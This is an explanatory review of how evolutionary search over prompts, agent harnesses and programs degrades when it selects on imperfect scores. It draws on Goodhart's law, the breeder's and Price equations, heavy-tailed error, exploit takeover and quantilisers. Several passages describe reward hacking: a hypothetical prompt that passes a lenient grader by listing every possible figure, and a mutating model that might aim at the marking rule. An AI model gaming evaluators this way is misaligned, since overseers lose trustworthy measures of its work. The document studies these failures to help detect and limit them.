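# How selection on imperfect scores degrades populations of automatically varied AI components

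## How AI components are varied and selected

Evolutionary search improves something by making altered copies of it, scoring them and building the next round from the best scorers. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, first on numerical designs and later on computer programs. In the past few years they have applied it to parts of AI systems: the instructions a language model works from, the code around the model, and sometimes the model's own weights, which are the numbers set during training. A language model now usually writes the altered copies, and a program or a set of test questions scores them, so a search can test thousands of versions with very little human attention. Google opened the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In the announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria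 and Tamulevičius (2026) quote the payments company Klarna, which ran the system on one training pipeline for three weeks and explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs.

Such a search selects variants by a score that only approximates what the designers want. A higher score often reflects real improvement, but it can also come from luck, a flaw in the scoring, or skill at one narrow kind of task. Each round starts from the previous round's winners, so variants selected by mistake are used to produce new ones. Below, a *component* is the thing the search varies, and the *population* is the set of variants from which it draws the parents of new ones.

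### One generation of a search

Three systems recur in this literature. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which shows a language model two earlier programs in order of score and has it write a third. Repeating this about a million times produced larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than any previously known. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*), edits whole code files instead of single functions and needs only thousands of model samples. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *GEPA*) evolves prompts by having a language model read the record of a run with a given prompt, including error messages, and rewrite the prompt accordingly.

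All three start from a simple working version and an *evaluator*, the program, test set or model that scores each variant. Each pass through the loop, called a generation, has four steps.

The search begins by choosing parents. The crudest rule always copies the current top scorer. More often, the system draws at random with odds that favour high scorers, and *selection pressure* is how strongly they do so. Taking the best of 16 applies strong pressure, while taking anything from the top half applies weak pressure. FunSearch favours short, high-scoring programs. GEPA finds the prompts that are the best so far on at least one test item, drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every item, and draws from the rest in proportion to how many items each one leads. *SkillForge* (2026), a method for evolving an agent's written procedures, by contrast gives weaker procedures a higher chance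 of revision, provided their scores fall within a set band.

The next step is variation. Older evolutionary algorithms made random changes, such as flipping a bit or replacing a branch of a program with a random one. A language model makes informed changes instead. The search puts the parent in a prompt, usually with its score and sometimes with a record of its failures, along with a request for a new version. In one *LEVI* (2026) prompt, the instruction is to keep the core algorithm and change the constants, secondary heuristics, edge-case handling and implementation details. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to take the size of the change as an input, so the search can set the amount of mutation to low, medium or high.

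The evaluator then runs the child and returns one or more numbers. If the task is to find a large graph with some property, AlphaEvolve's evaluator runs the evolved code, checks that the graph it builds has the property and returns the graph's size. For an agent, the evaluator is more likely to run the agent on a set of questions with known answers and return the share it gets right.

Finally, an *acceptance rule* determines which variants are kept. GEPA tests a parent and its child on the same small batch of tasks and adds the child to its pool only if the child scores higher. It then scores the added child on a larger validation set. FunSearch stores every program that runs within its limits and produces valid output. SkillForge deletes its lowest-scoring active procedure whenever the collection exceeds a fixed size. Some systems also keep an *archive* of past variants, including weak ones,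 and can still draw parents from it.

### What engineers vary

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into methods that change the model's weights and methods that change the structure around it. It describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the structure as faster and easier to undo.

Prompts are the simplest case. For a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, GEPA started from a one-sentence instruction for writing the second query. The evolved prompt includes an explanation that the first search tends to cover only one of the things the question is about, and an instruction to look for what is missing. One of its examples is about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, and presumably comes from a question used during the optimization.

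A *skill* is a reusable written procedure. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes the typical skill as a document, with optional scripts and reference material, that an agent consults when a task calls for it. A *harness* is the larger system of prompts, tools, memory and control flow around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In the usual arrangement, described in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), one agent works through a benchmark with the current harness, a second reads the records of those attempts and edits the harness, and the cycle repeats. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the same model does both jobs. It groups its failures into patterns and drafts small edits to address them. The loop merges the edits that pass and only logs the others.

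AlphaEvolve varies programs. A search can also vary weights. *T-GADE* (2026) cites evolutionary model merging, which combines several trained models into a new one. Siper and colleagues' system varies policies, the rules by which an agent picks its next action. It mutates them in plain language and then translates them into executable code. These categories have started to overlap. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) alternates between editing the harness and training the model that works inside it, and the newly trained model then drafts the next round of harness edits.

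### Proxy score and true quality

The *proxy score* is the number a search uses to select variants, and *true quality* is what the designers want. Researchers cannot measure true quality directly, so they estimate it by using test items the search never saw, repeating evaluations, or auditing what a variant does.

For some problems, the score and the goal are almost the same. A cap set is better if it is larger, provided no three of its points are in a line, and a short program can check both (though even mathematical evaluators have had loopholes, as the case reports will show). Business problems leave more room for the score and the goal to differ. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the retailer Coolblue wanted enough stock on its shelves, and it gave AlphaEvolve a score that combined forecast error over the first seven days and over the full 28, with a strict penalty for forecasts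 that were too low. That score is sensible, but somebody had to design it, and the search optimises the score rather than the stock on the shelves.

A score can be quick to write, but finding the right one may take far longer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that setting up a problem took, on average, no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical experts using the same system, describes them spending many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

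### Goodhart's law

The general principle predates this software. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to control outcomes with it. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, restates the principle for optimisation in general, saying that optimising hard magnifies small gaps between the stated goal and the real one.

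Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise, and the winners are predictably worse than they look.
- *Extremal*: very high scores lie in a region where the relationship that held for ordinary cases no longer does.
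- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together for some indirect reason, and acting to raise the proxy leaves the goal behind.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals games the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example of the causal variant. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a model trained to predict quality may learn to favor length. Selecting answers by its predictions then yields longer answers that are no better.

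Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scores. They mostly consider a single cut-off, where everything above some score passes. In a footnote, they note that evolution is an important special case, because each generation comes from the states selected in the previous one.

### Four failures in a population of twenty

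Suppose a company wants an agent that answers staff questions from its purchasing records. It has 20 candidate prompts and scores each on the same 16 test questions. Twelve ask the agent to look up a figure, and four ask for a calculation. A short program marks a reply correct if the right figure appears anywhere in it. After each generation, the five best prompts survive and a language model writes three variants of each, which brings the population back to 20.

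Suppose first that all 20 prompts are equally good, and that each would answer 60 per cent of such questions correctly in the long run. Their scores will still differ by chance. If the answers are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 13 out of 16, or 81 per cent. The company has therefore picked a prompt that is no better than the ones it threw away. On fresh questions its score falls back to around 60 per cent, and the difference, here 21 points, is its *inflation*. This is an example of the regressional variant. A selection set of 16 is small but realistic. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports experiments with sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, with the results checked against 600 others.

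A variant might instruct the agent to reply with every figure that could be the answer. The right one is nearly always in the list, so the prompt scores 16 out of 16, but the staff get replies they can't use. This is an *exploit*, a high score obtained through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Fresh questions don't reveal it, because the same program marks them and the prompt scores just as well, so its inflation is zero. Somebody has to read the replies or mark them in a different way. A search that stumbles on such a trick is probably closest to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since nothing in the search intends to cheat. The case would be adversarial if the model writing the variants had worked out the marking rule and aimed at it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its own models too weak for that and warned that later ones might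 not be.

A third kind of winner earns its score but does well on only some types of question. Suppose one prompt tells the agent to quote the records word for word. It gets all 12 look-up questions right and all four calculations wrong, for a score of 12 out of 16. It beats a more even prompt that gets nine look-ups and two calculations right, for a score of 11. If half the questions staff really ask are calculations, the winner would answer 50 per cent of all questions correctly and the loser 62.5 per cent. The wrong prompt won because of the test's mix of questions, not because of luck or a faulty marking program. Such *specialisation* does no harm in a company whose staff only look things up. It becomes *overspecialisation* when the tasks it gives up matter. Scoring each question type separately reveals the problem, which a single average hides.

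The last failure, a loss of variety, may not show up in any prompt's score. Suppose one prompt survives the first cut. It and its three variants then make up four of the 20 prompts. If all four survive the next cut, they and their variants fill 16 places, and if this line supplies all five survivors of the following cut, it fills all 20. Such a *takeover* can happen in only three generations, and a lucky prompt or an exploit can take over as easily as a good prompt. The company is left with 20 near copies of one idea. A prompt that had the agent write code for its calculations, for example, may have been lost, and further rounds mostly reword what is left.

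Using a language model to write the mutations can make this loss of diversity worse. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) followed 150 chains of 300 successive model-written mutations and found that 71 per cent of the chains visited fewer than 100 distinct programs, while classical random mutation reached about 270. Some searches therefore impose a *diversity constraint*, a rule that retains different kinds of variant even when their scores are lower. Goodhart's law doesn't really cover the loss of diversity, because a population can collapse into copies even when the score perfectly measures what the designers want.

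Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Adding test questions reduces the effect of luck but does not remove the exploit. A stricter marking program does not correct a test with the wrong mix of questions. Fixing all of these problems would still not restore a line of prompts that has died out.

The following sections present the evidence on these failures, first from theory, then from experiments, case reports, trials of safeguards and audits. Theory gives the size of an effect under stated assumptions that may not hold in real searches. Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, usually on a small system. Case reports show that something went wrong in a search people were actually running, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Trials of safeguards test whether a particular defence works, and audits check how much of a published gain is real.

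## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect score

The 20 purchasing prompts in the example above were equally good, so the winner's whole lead was luck. Variants usually differ in quality, and then some of the lead is real. Animal breeders faced the same problem, because a cow that gives a lot of milk may have good genes or may just have had a good year. By the 1930s they had worked out how much of such a lead is real.

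### Luck in the best of K

Suppose a variant's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions across the variants, with standard deviations s and e. The search scores K variants and keeps the one with the highest score.

Scores spread more widely than quality does, with a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²). The highest of K draws from a normal distribution lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is about 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. So the winner's score should beat the average by κσ. To estimate how much of that lead is quality, multiply it by h² = s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. This gives three quantities for the winner:

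- expected lead in score: κσ
- expected lead in quality: h²κσ
- expected overstatement: (1 − h²)κσ

The second is the *breeder's equation*, R = h²S. The response to selection (R) is the parents' lead over the population average (S) multiplied by the heritable share of that lead (h²). The third is the *optimiser's curse*, the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

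Suppose the quality of 16 variants has a standard deviation of 2 points and the test error has a standard deviation of 6 points. A test of about 67 questions has an error of that size for a prompt that answers 60 per cent of such questions correctly. Then σ is 6.3 and h² is 0.1. The winner scores about 11.2 points above the average variant, but only about 1.1 of those points reflect better quality and the rest are luck.

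| Variants tried | Error (points) | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 6 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 256 | 6 | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 3 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Trying more variants increases the real gain slowly, because κ grows slowly, and it increases the apparent gain faster. Halving the error nearly doubles the real gain but takes four times as many questions. A designer with a fixed number of test answers must therefore choose between testing more variants and measuring each one more accurately. Testing 64 variants with an error of 6 points, 16 with an error of 3, or 4 with an error of 1.5 takes the same number of answers, and the winner's real lead is about 1.5, 2.0 and 1.6 points respectively.

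The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the option with the highest score is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the simulated figures in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, but still found that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

Researchers on genetic algorithms, an older kind of evolutionary method, call κ the *selection intensity*. *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* traces the idea from population genetics to Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen's 1993 model of how fast a genetic algorithm converges, and then to Miller and Goldberg's 1995 version, which allows for noisy scores. Keeping the top 10 per cent of a large population has an intensity of 1.75, almost the same as taking the best of 16, so the figures above apply to both.

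In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang adapt the breeder's equation to a loop that compares several rewrites with one current version. All the rewrites face the same questions and the same opponent, so their scores share some error. If the current version happened to do badly on those questions, every rewrite looks good. This shared error doesn't affect which rewrite wins, but it distorts the winner's apparent improvement over the current version. The distortion averages out to zero if the questions are fresh.

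### How quality falls while every change reports a gain

Selection on a noisy score is inefficient, but the winner is still better than the average variant. The winner can be worse than its parent, though, if the variants are on average worse than the parent, as rewrites of an already decent prompt often are.

Hu and Tang analyse an extreme case in which every rewrite does the same amount of harm, so the rewrites' scores differ only because of noise. The loop draws fresh test questions each generation and accepts the best-scoring rewrite only when it appears to beat the current version. Expected quality falls steadily, yet every accepted change has a positive measured gain.

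Suppose each rewrite lowers quality by 3 points, the scoring error is 6 points and independent for each rewrite, and the loop tries four rewrites at a time. Each rewrite has a 31 per cent chance of appearing to be an improvement, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 77 per cent. The loop then loses an average of 2.3 points of quality per generation, while the average measured gain from an accepted change is about 4.8 points. After ten generations, the log contains roughly eight apparent improvements totalling 37 points, but the component is 23 points worse. Trying 16 rewrites at a time increases the loss, because the loop then accepts a harmful change almost every generation. Cutting the error to 1.5 points reduces the loss to about a quarter of a point per generation.

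The designers could detect this particular decline by plotting the current version's score on each new set of questions before any selection. Because the questions are new each time, these scores are not inflated by selection, and the plot would slope downwards. Adding up the reported gains would be misleading.

The assumption that rewrites do harm on average is realistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments with small Qwen models rewriting their own instructions, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first improved on the version they started from, and the average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points. But the effects of the rewrites varied by roughly 5 to 8 points in the pilot runs for four combinations of model and task, and selection can exploit such variation. Suppose, in the example above, that rewrites still make the component 3 points worse on average but their effects vary by 6. The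 average accepted change then improves the component by about 2.2 points. If the effects vary by only 2, the average accepted change makes it about 2.2 points worse. The break-even point is a spread of around 4, though a stricter acceptance rule would move it.

### Separating selection from variation

The Price equation, published by the population geneticist George Price in the early 1970s, gives a general way to do this accounting. It splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. If each parent leaves one descendant on average, it reads:

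change in average quality = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's quality, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and Δz is the average difference in quality between those descendants and the parent. The first term, the covariance between quality and number of descendants, is positive when better variants leave more descendants. The second term is the average change in quality from parent to descendant, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few lines. He writes the new average as a sum over ancestors, each weighted by the share of the new population descended from it. Then he adds and subtracts the average that would result if every descendant exactly matched its ancestor.

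Under the survival rule in the purchasing example, five of 20 survive and each produces three variants. Quality again varies by 2 points and the error is 6. The survivors score 7.7 points above average but are only 0.8 points better, so the selection term is +0.8. Variants make up three quarters of the new population, and if they are on average 3 points worse than their parents, the second term is −2.25. The population therefore gets worse by about 1.5 points before the next cut.

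Even a perfect test would raise the selection term only to 2.4, and the population would improve by less than 0.2 points per generation. With the noisy test, the population declines if variants are more than about one point worse than their parents. A designer who sees quality falling may therefore need a better way of writing variants more than a better test, and comparing the two terms indicates which would help more.

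The biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen call the equation a tautology that offers no insight. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, in the sense that it is always true, but defends it as a way of seeing what different cases of selection have in common. It cannot predict the next generation without a model of how variants and scores arise, but it is enough here because the question is where a decline comes from.

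The two terms often work against each other. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the equation as expressing "a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay". As a component gets better, fewer rewrites improve it, so the decay grows, and the remaining improvements become too small for the test to detect. The search should therefore stall below the best achievable quality. Hu and Tang compare this to the *drift barrier* in population genetics, the point beyond which natural selection cannot refine a trait because chance outweighs the remaining advantages. They treat the level at which the search stalls as only a rough guide, since the mix of good and bad proposals changes as the component does.

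### Heavy tails

With normal errors, picking the best of 256 always beats picking the best of 16, though not by much. This holds because normal errors become rare extremely quickly as they get larger. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for returns on shares.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a search that keeps every variant scoring above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. If the score's error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the variants that pass returns to that of an unselected variant. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the variants that pass grows without limit. Both results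 assume that error and quality are independent.

When large errors are extremely rare, a variant is more likely to get a very high score through a combination of quality and luck. But when they are less rare, a single large error is enough, and it is as likely to affect a mediocre variant as a good one.

Exploits are an obvious source of freak errors in a search over AI components. This example again uses a quality spread of 2 points and an error of 6, but now one variant in 1,000 contains an exploit that earns full marks. Good and bad variants are equally likely to contain it, and the search breaks ties at random. The best of 16 is still 1.1 points better than average, and the best of 100 is 1.4 points better. But the best of 1,000 is only about 0.75 points better, because 63 per cent of batches that size contain an exploit. The best of 5,000 is about as good as a random draw.

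If variants with the exploit are also 30 points worse than average, because they skip the task, the best of 16 is still 0.6 points better than a random draw, but the best of 100 is 1.4 points worse and the best of 1,000 is about 18 points worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that best-of-n selection can only return what the underlying model produced, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws.

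This example also shows that capping the score is only a partial remedy. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out their catastrophic case, but here the score is capped at full marks and exploits still accumulate at that maximum.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several combinations of tails, tracking the correlation between score and quality among the variants that pass. In its terms, Goodhart's law is *weak* if that correlation goes to zero and *strong* if it turns negative, so that higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a *benign* form, in which the correlation goes to zero but quality keeps rising.

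| Quality | Error (independent of quality) | Effect of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising, though score and quality become nearly uncorrelated at the top (benign) |
| Bounded | Exponential | Quality rises, then levels off (weak) |
| Bounded | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the unselected average (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an almost perfect guide |

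(Papers use these terms differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where quality falls to its minimum, so the third row would not qualify.) As Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, selection stays useful when quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of quality. They add that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

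For the more troublesome tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction equal to the spread of the error divided by the spread of quality. If a score correlates 0.9 with quality, the minimum is the top 49 per cent. At a correlation of 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Hardly any test used in a search is that good. In the running example the ratio is 3, so the rule would forbid selection, yet with normal errors picking the best of 16 gains 1.1 points. Whether selection helps at a given correlation can therefore depend on the tail of the error distribution, which the designers have probably never measured. A heavy tail does not always matter in practice, either. In one case where both quality and error follow power laws and the error is 256 times smaller, El-Mhamdi and Hoang see the strong effect only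 when selecting about one candidate in four million.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimising an imperfect score starts to do harm, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a limit set on principle. The argument is weaker for a single component, because its designers can remeasure each round's winners in a different way. They would notice the harm after it had started, provided the second measurement did not share the first one's flaw.

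Limiting the number of samples also provides some protection. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem shows that when training changes a model's weights and penalises it for moving away from its starting point, heavy-tailed error means the model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while hardly moving and becoming no more useful. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of tails, because the reward it can reach grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. The bound covers one round of sampling from a fixed model, whereas an evolutionary search uses the winners as parents, so its next round samples from a different distribution.

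### When error depends on quality

The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores of two open reward models (models trained to predict human ratings) looked mostly light-tailed. Their theorem implies that optimising against such scores is safe if that assumption holds. But earlier experiments had found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related.

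They also show that selection can fail even when the score's error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for variants more than one unit from the average and has a normal error with a variance of 4 for the rest. Selecting ever higher scores then brings the expected quality back to the average, because only the variants in the middle get errors large enough to reach the highest scores.

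For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the benign result still holds when error and quality are correlated, as long as quality varies more than the error. In the running example quality varies less, and their formula implies that selection turns harmful once the correlation drops below minus one third. At minus one half, the highest-scoring of 16 variants is on average about 0.7 points worse than the average variant, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. Such a correlation would arise if the evaluator overrated the worse variants, for instance because they are longer or more confident.

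When the error depends on quality, a lighter-tailed error can also do damage faster than a heavier-tailed one. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go with low quality. Doubling the score threshold there cuts expected quality to a quarter with one tail setting and to a sixteenth with a lighter tail. In a still worse example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst variants. The expected quality of the selected variants then falls without limit.

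El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated 0.8 with the real goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the real goal, under 2 per cent of the 56,539 that the best candidate would have reached. The simulation is a toy, and they call it only suggestive. Still, it shows that selecting the top scorer can give a very poor result even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal.

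In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a similar curve with a different argument. They prove, under their own assumptions, that an agent with a misspecified goal does best when its capabilities are limited by the right amount.

### How fast an inherited exploit spreads

If a one-off selection picks a component that exploits the score, the result is one bad component, but in an evolving population that component also has descendants. Goldberg and Deb introduced *takeover time* to compare four common ways of choosing parents. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best individual fill the whole population, when the population starts with one copy and only selection operates.

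If every descendant inherits the exploit, and variants with it leave r times as many descendants as the rest, the ratio of variants with the exploit to variants without it is multiplied by r every generation. With r = 5, an exploit that starts in one variant in 1,000, a ratio of 1 to 999, reaches a ratio of 3,125 to 999 after five generations, or 76 per cent of the population. Keeping only the top 10 per cent spreads the exploit faster, because each survivor then leaves ten descendants.

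| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the reproduction rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 11% | 38% | 76% | 94% |
| Only the top 10% reproduce | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An exploit is hard to spot early on, when it is still easy to remove. In the slower case, someone reading random variants after the second generation would need to read about 41 on average to find one with the exploit. Three generations later, three-quarters of the variants have it.

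Weaker selection delays the takeover. With a 10 per cent advantage, the exploit takes about 72 generations to spread from one in 1,000 to half the population. It is also more likely to die out by chance early on. If the number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution, a single variant with a 10 per cent advantage dies out about 82 per cent of the time, and one with a fivefold advantage less than 1 per cent of the time. The same odds apply to a real improvement with the same advantage, so weakening selection to slow exploits also slows real improvements.

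An exploit can stay common even when variation often breaks it. If it has a fivefold selective advantage and one rewrite in five destroys it, variants carrying it still settle at 75 per cent of the population. It disappears only if more than four in five rewrites destroy it. Variation also keeps producing new exploits. A population that adds 15 variants per generation, each with a one in 1,000 chance of containing a given exploit, has a 53 per cent chance of producing it at least once within 50 generations.

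A single lineage can take over a population by chance, without any advantage. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, propose a "noise takeover time" as one measure of this random drift. Under standard population genetics, a population of 20 variants that reproduce entirely at random would take roughly 40 generations to descend from a single ancestor.

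### Inherited errors, reused tests and variation aimed at flaws

Many errors in these searches persist from one generation to the next, but the breeder's equation assumes that error disappears between generations, like the cow's good year. If a variant scores well because it suits the particular questions in the test, its descendants will probably suit them too, as long as the test stays the same. In the best-of-16 example, nine tenths of the winner's lead is error. If descendants inherited that error as faithfully as quality, the search would accumulate error nine times as fast as quality.

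Most systems reuse their test questions, so the result about steady decline does not directly apply to them. Hu and Tang describe an effect that may counter the decline, which they call *lock-in*. A current version that won by luck keeps its lucky score, and every later rewrite has to beat that score. Suppose the score is 10 points too high and the rewrites' scores have fresh errors with a standard deviation of 6 points. A rewrite that is really 3 points worse is then accepted 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent against an accurately scored version. But a rewrite that is 3 points better is accepted only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent. Lock-in keeps out both harmful and helpful rewrites, and its overall effect depends on how much of the lucky error the rewrites share, which cannot be derived from the model.

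All the calculations above also assume that variants come from a fixed distribution, so exploits appear at a constant rate. A language model that reads the evaluator's error messages and past scores can use them to generate variants, so the rate can change. If this information raises the rate of exploits from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one rises from 1.6 to 28 per cent.

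Optimisation can make a score's error depend on quality even without an outright exploit. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model from employment economics in which workers neglect duties that nobody measures. They assume that quality has many dimensions, that the evaluator covers only some of them, and that the agent has limited effort to divide. In their model, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluator misses. A word limit on a prompt creates a similar trade-off, because every sentence that helps on the test takes the place of one that might have helped elsewhere. They expect the gap to widen for agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools give at least 55 aspects of quality to check and 20 give at least 210, so an evaluator that doubles its coverage when the number of tools doubles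 still covers a smaller share of them.

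## Limits on how hard to select

If strong selection on a flawed score eventually does harm, a designer can select less strongly. Several results bound how much a given amount of selection can change the outcome. Acceptance rules make it harder for a new variant to replace the current one, without changing how parents are chosen. Most of these guarantees cover a single round or decision, but a search involves hundreds.

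### Best of n

Theorists usually measure how far selection has moved a distribution by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the unselected one. This is the average, over the selected variants, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each variant's probability. It is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and is zero if selection left the distribution unchanged.

For the best of n draws, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Give each variant a rank u between 0 (the worst score the model could produce) and 1 (the best). An unselected variant is equally likely to have any rank. The winner ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

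divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Draws (n) | Divergence (nats) | Largest possible rise in any variant's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 times |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model produces just two different outputs, equally often, selection can at most pick the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the search takes. Similarly, selecting from a model that keeps writing the same few programs produces less divergence than the formula gives. The formula is accurate when even the model's most common output is rare. With 16 draws and a most common output that appears once in a million,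 the error is below 0.0005 nats.

Beirami and colleagues want the divergence to be small because a small value implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities, but it does not rule out a large increase in rare disasters. Suppose a change raises the chance of a disastrous variant from one in a billion to one in 100 and leaves the relative chances of all other variants unchanged. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats, less than a tenth of the figure for the best of 16, because the logarithm of the ten-million-fold increase is multiplied by one in 100. When errors have heavy tails, such rare cases can account for most of the expected harm. The results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang depend on that tail, which the divergence does not measure.

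Best-of-n selection cannot produce such a jump, because the density nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. For example, picking the best of 16 makes any given variant at most 16 times as likely. This cap is more useful than the divergence because it also limits expected harm.

### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a selection rule based on such a cap. Her *quantiliser* sorts the possible choices by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), says that if the possible choices are actions a human would be likely to take, such an agent is a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

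Let D(a) be the probability that the unselected process produces variant a. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest until the probabilities add to one. It therefore picks a with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an unselected variant. If one unselected variant in 10,000 deletes a customer's records, at most one selected variant in 100 does. The designer doesn't need to know which variants are harmful or where the score is inaccurate. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

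A random pick from the top 1 per cent limits selection to 1 in 100, whether the pool holds 100 variants or 5,000. Taking the single top scorer sets the same limit in a pool of 100, but selects harder as the search writes more variants. In the earlier example, one variant in 1,000 had an exploit that earned full marks and made it 30 points worse than average. The best of 5,000 is nearly always one of these. A random pick from the top 1 per cent has the exploit 10 per cent of the time and is on average about 1.5 points worse than an unselected variant. A random pick from the top 10 per cent has it 1 per cent of the time and is on average about 0.8 points better than an unselected variant.

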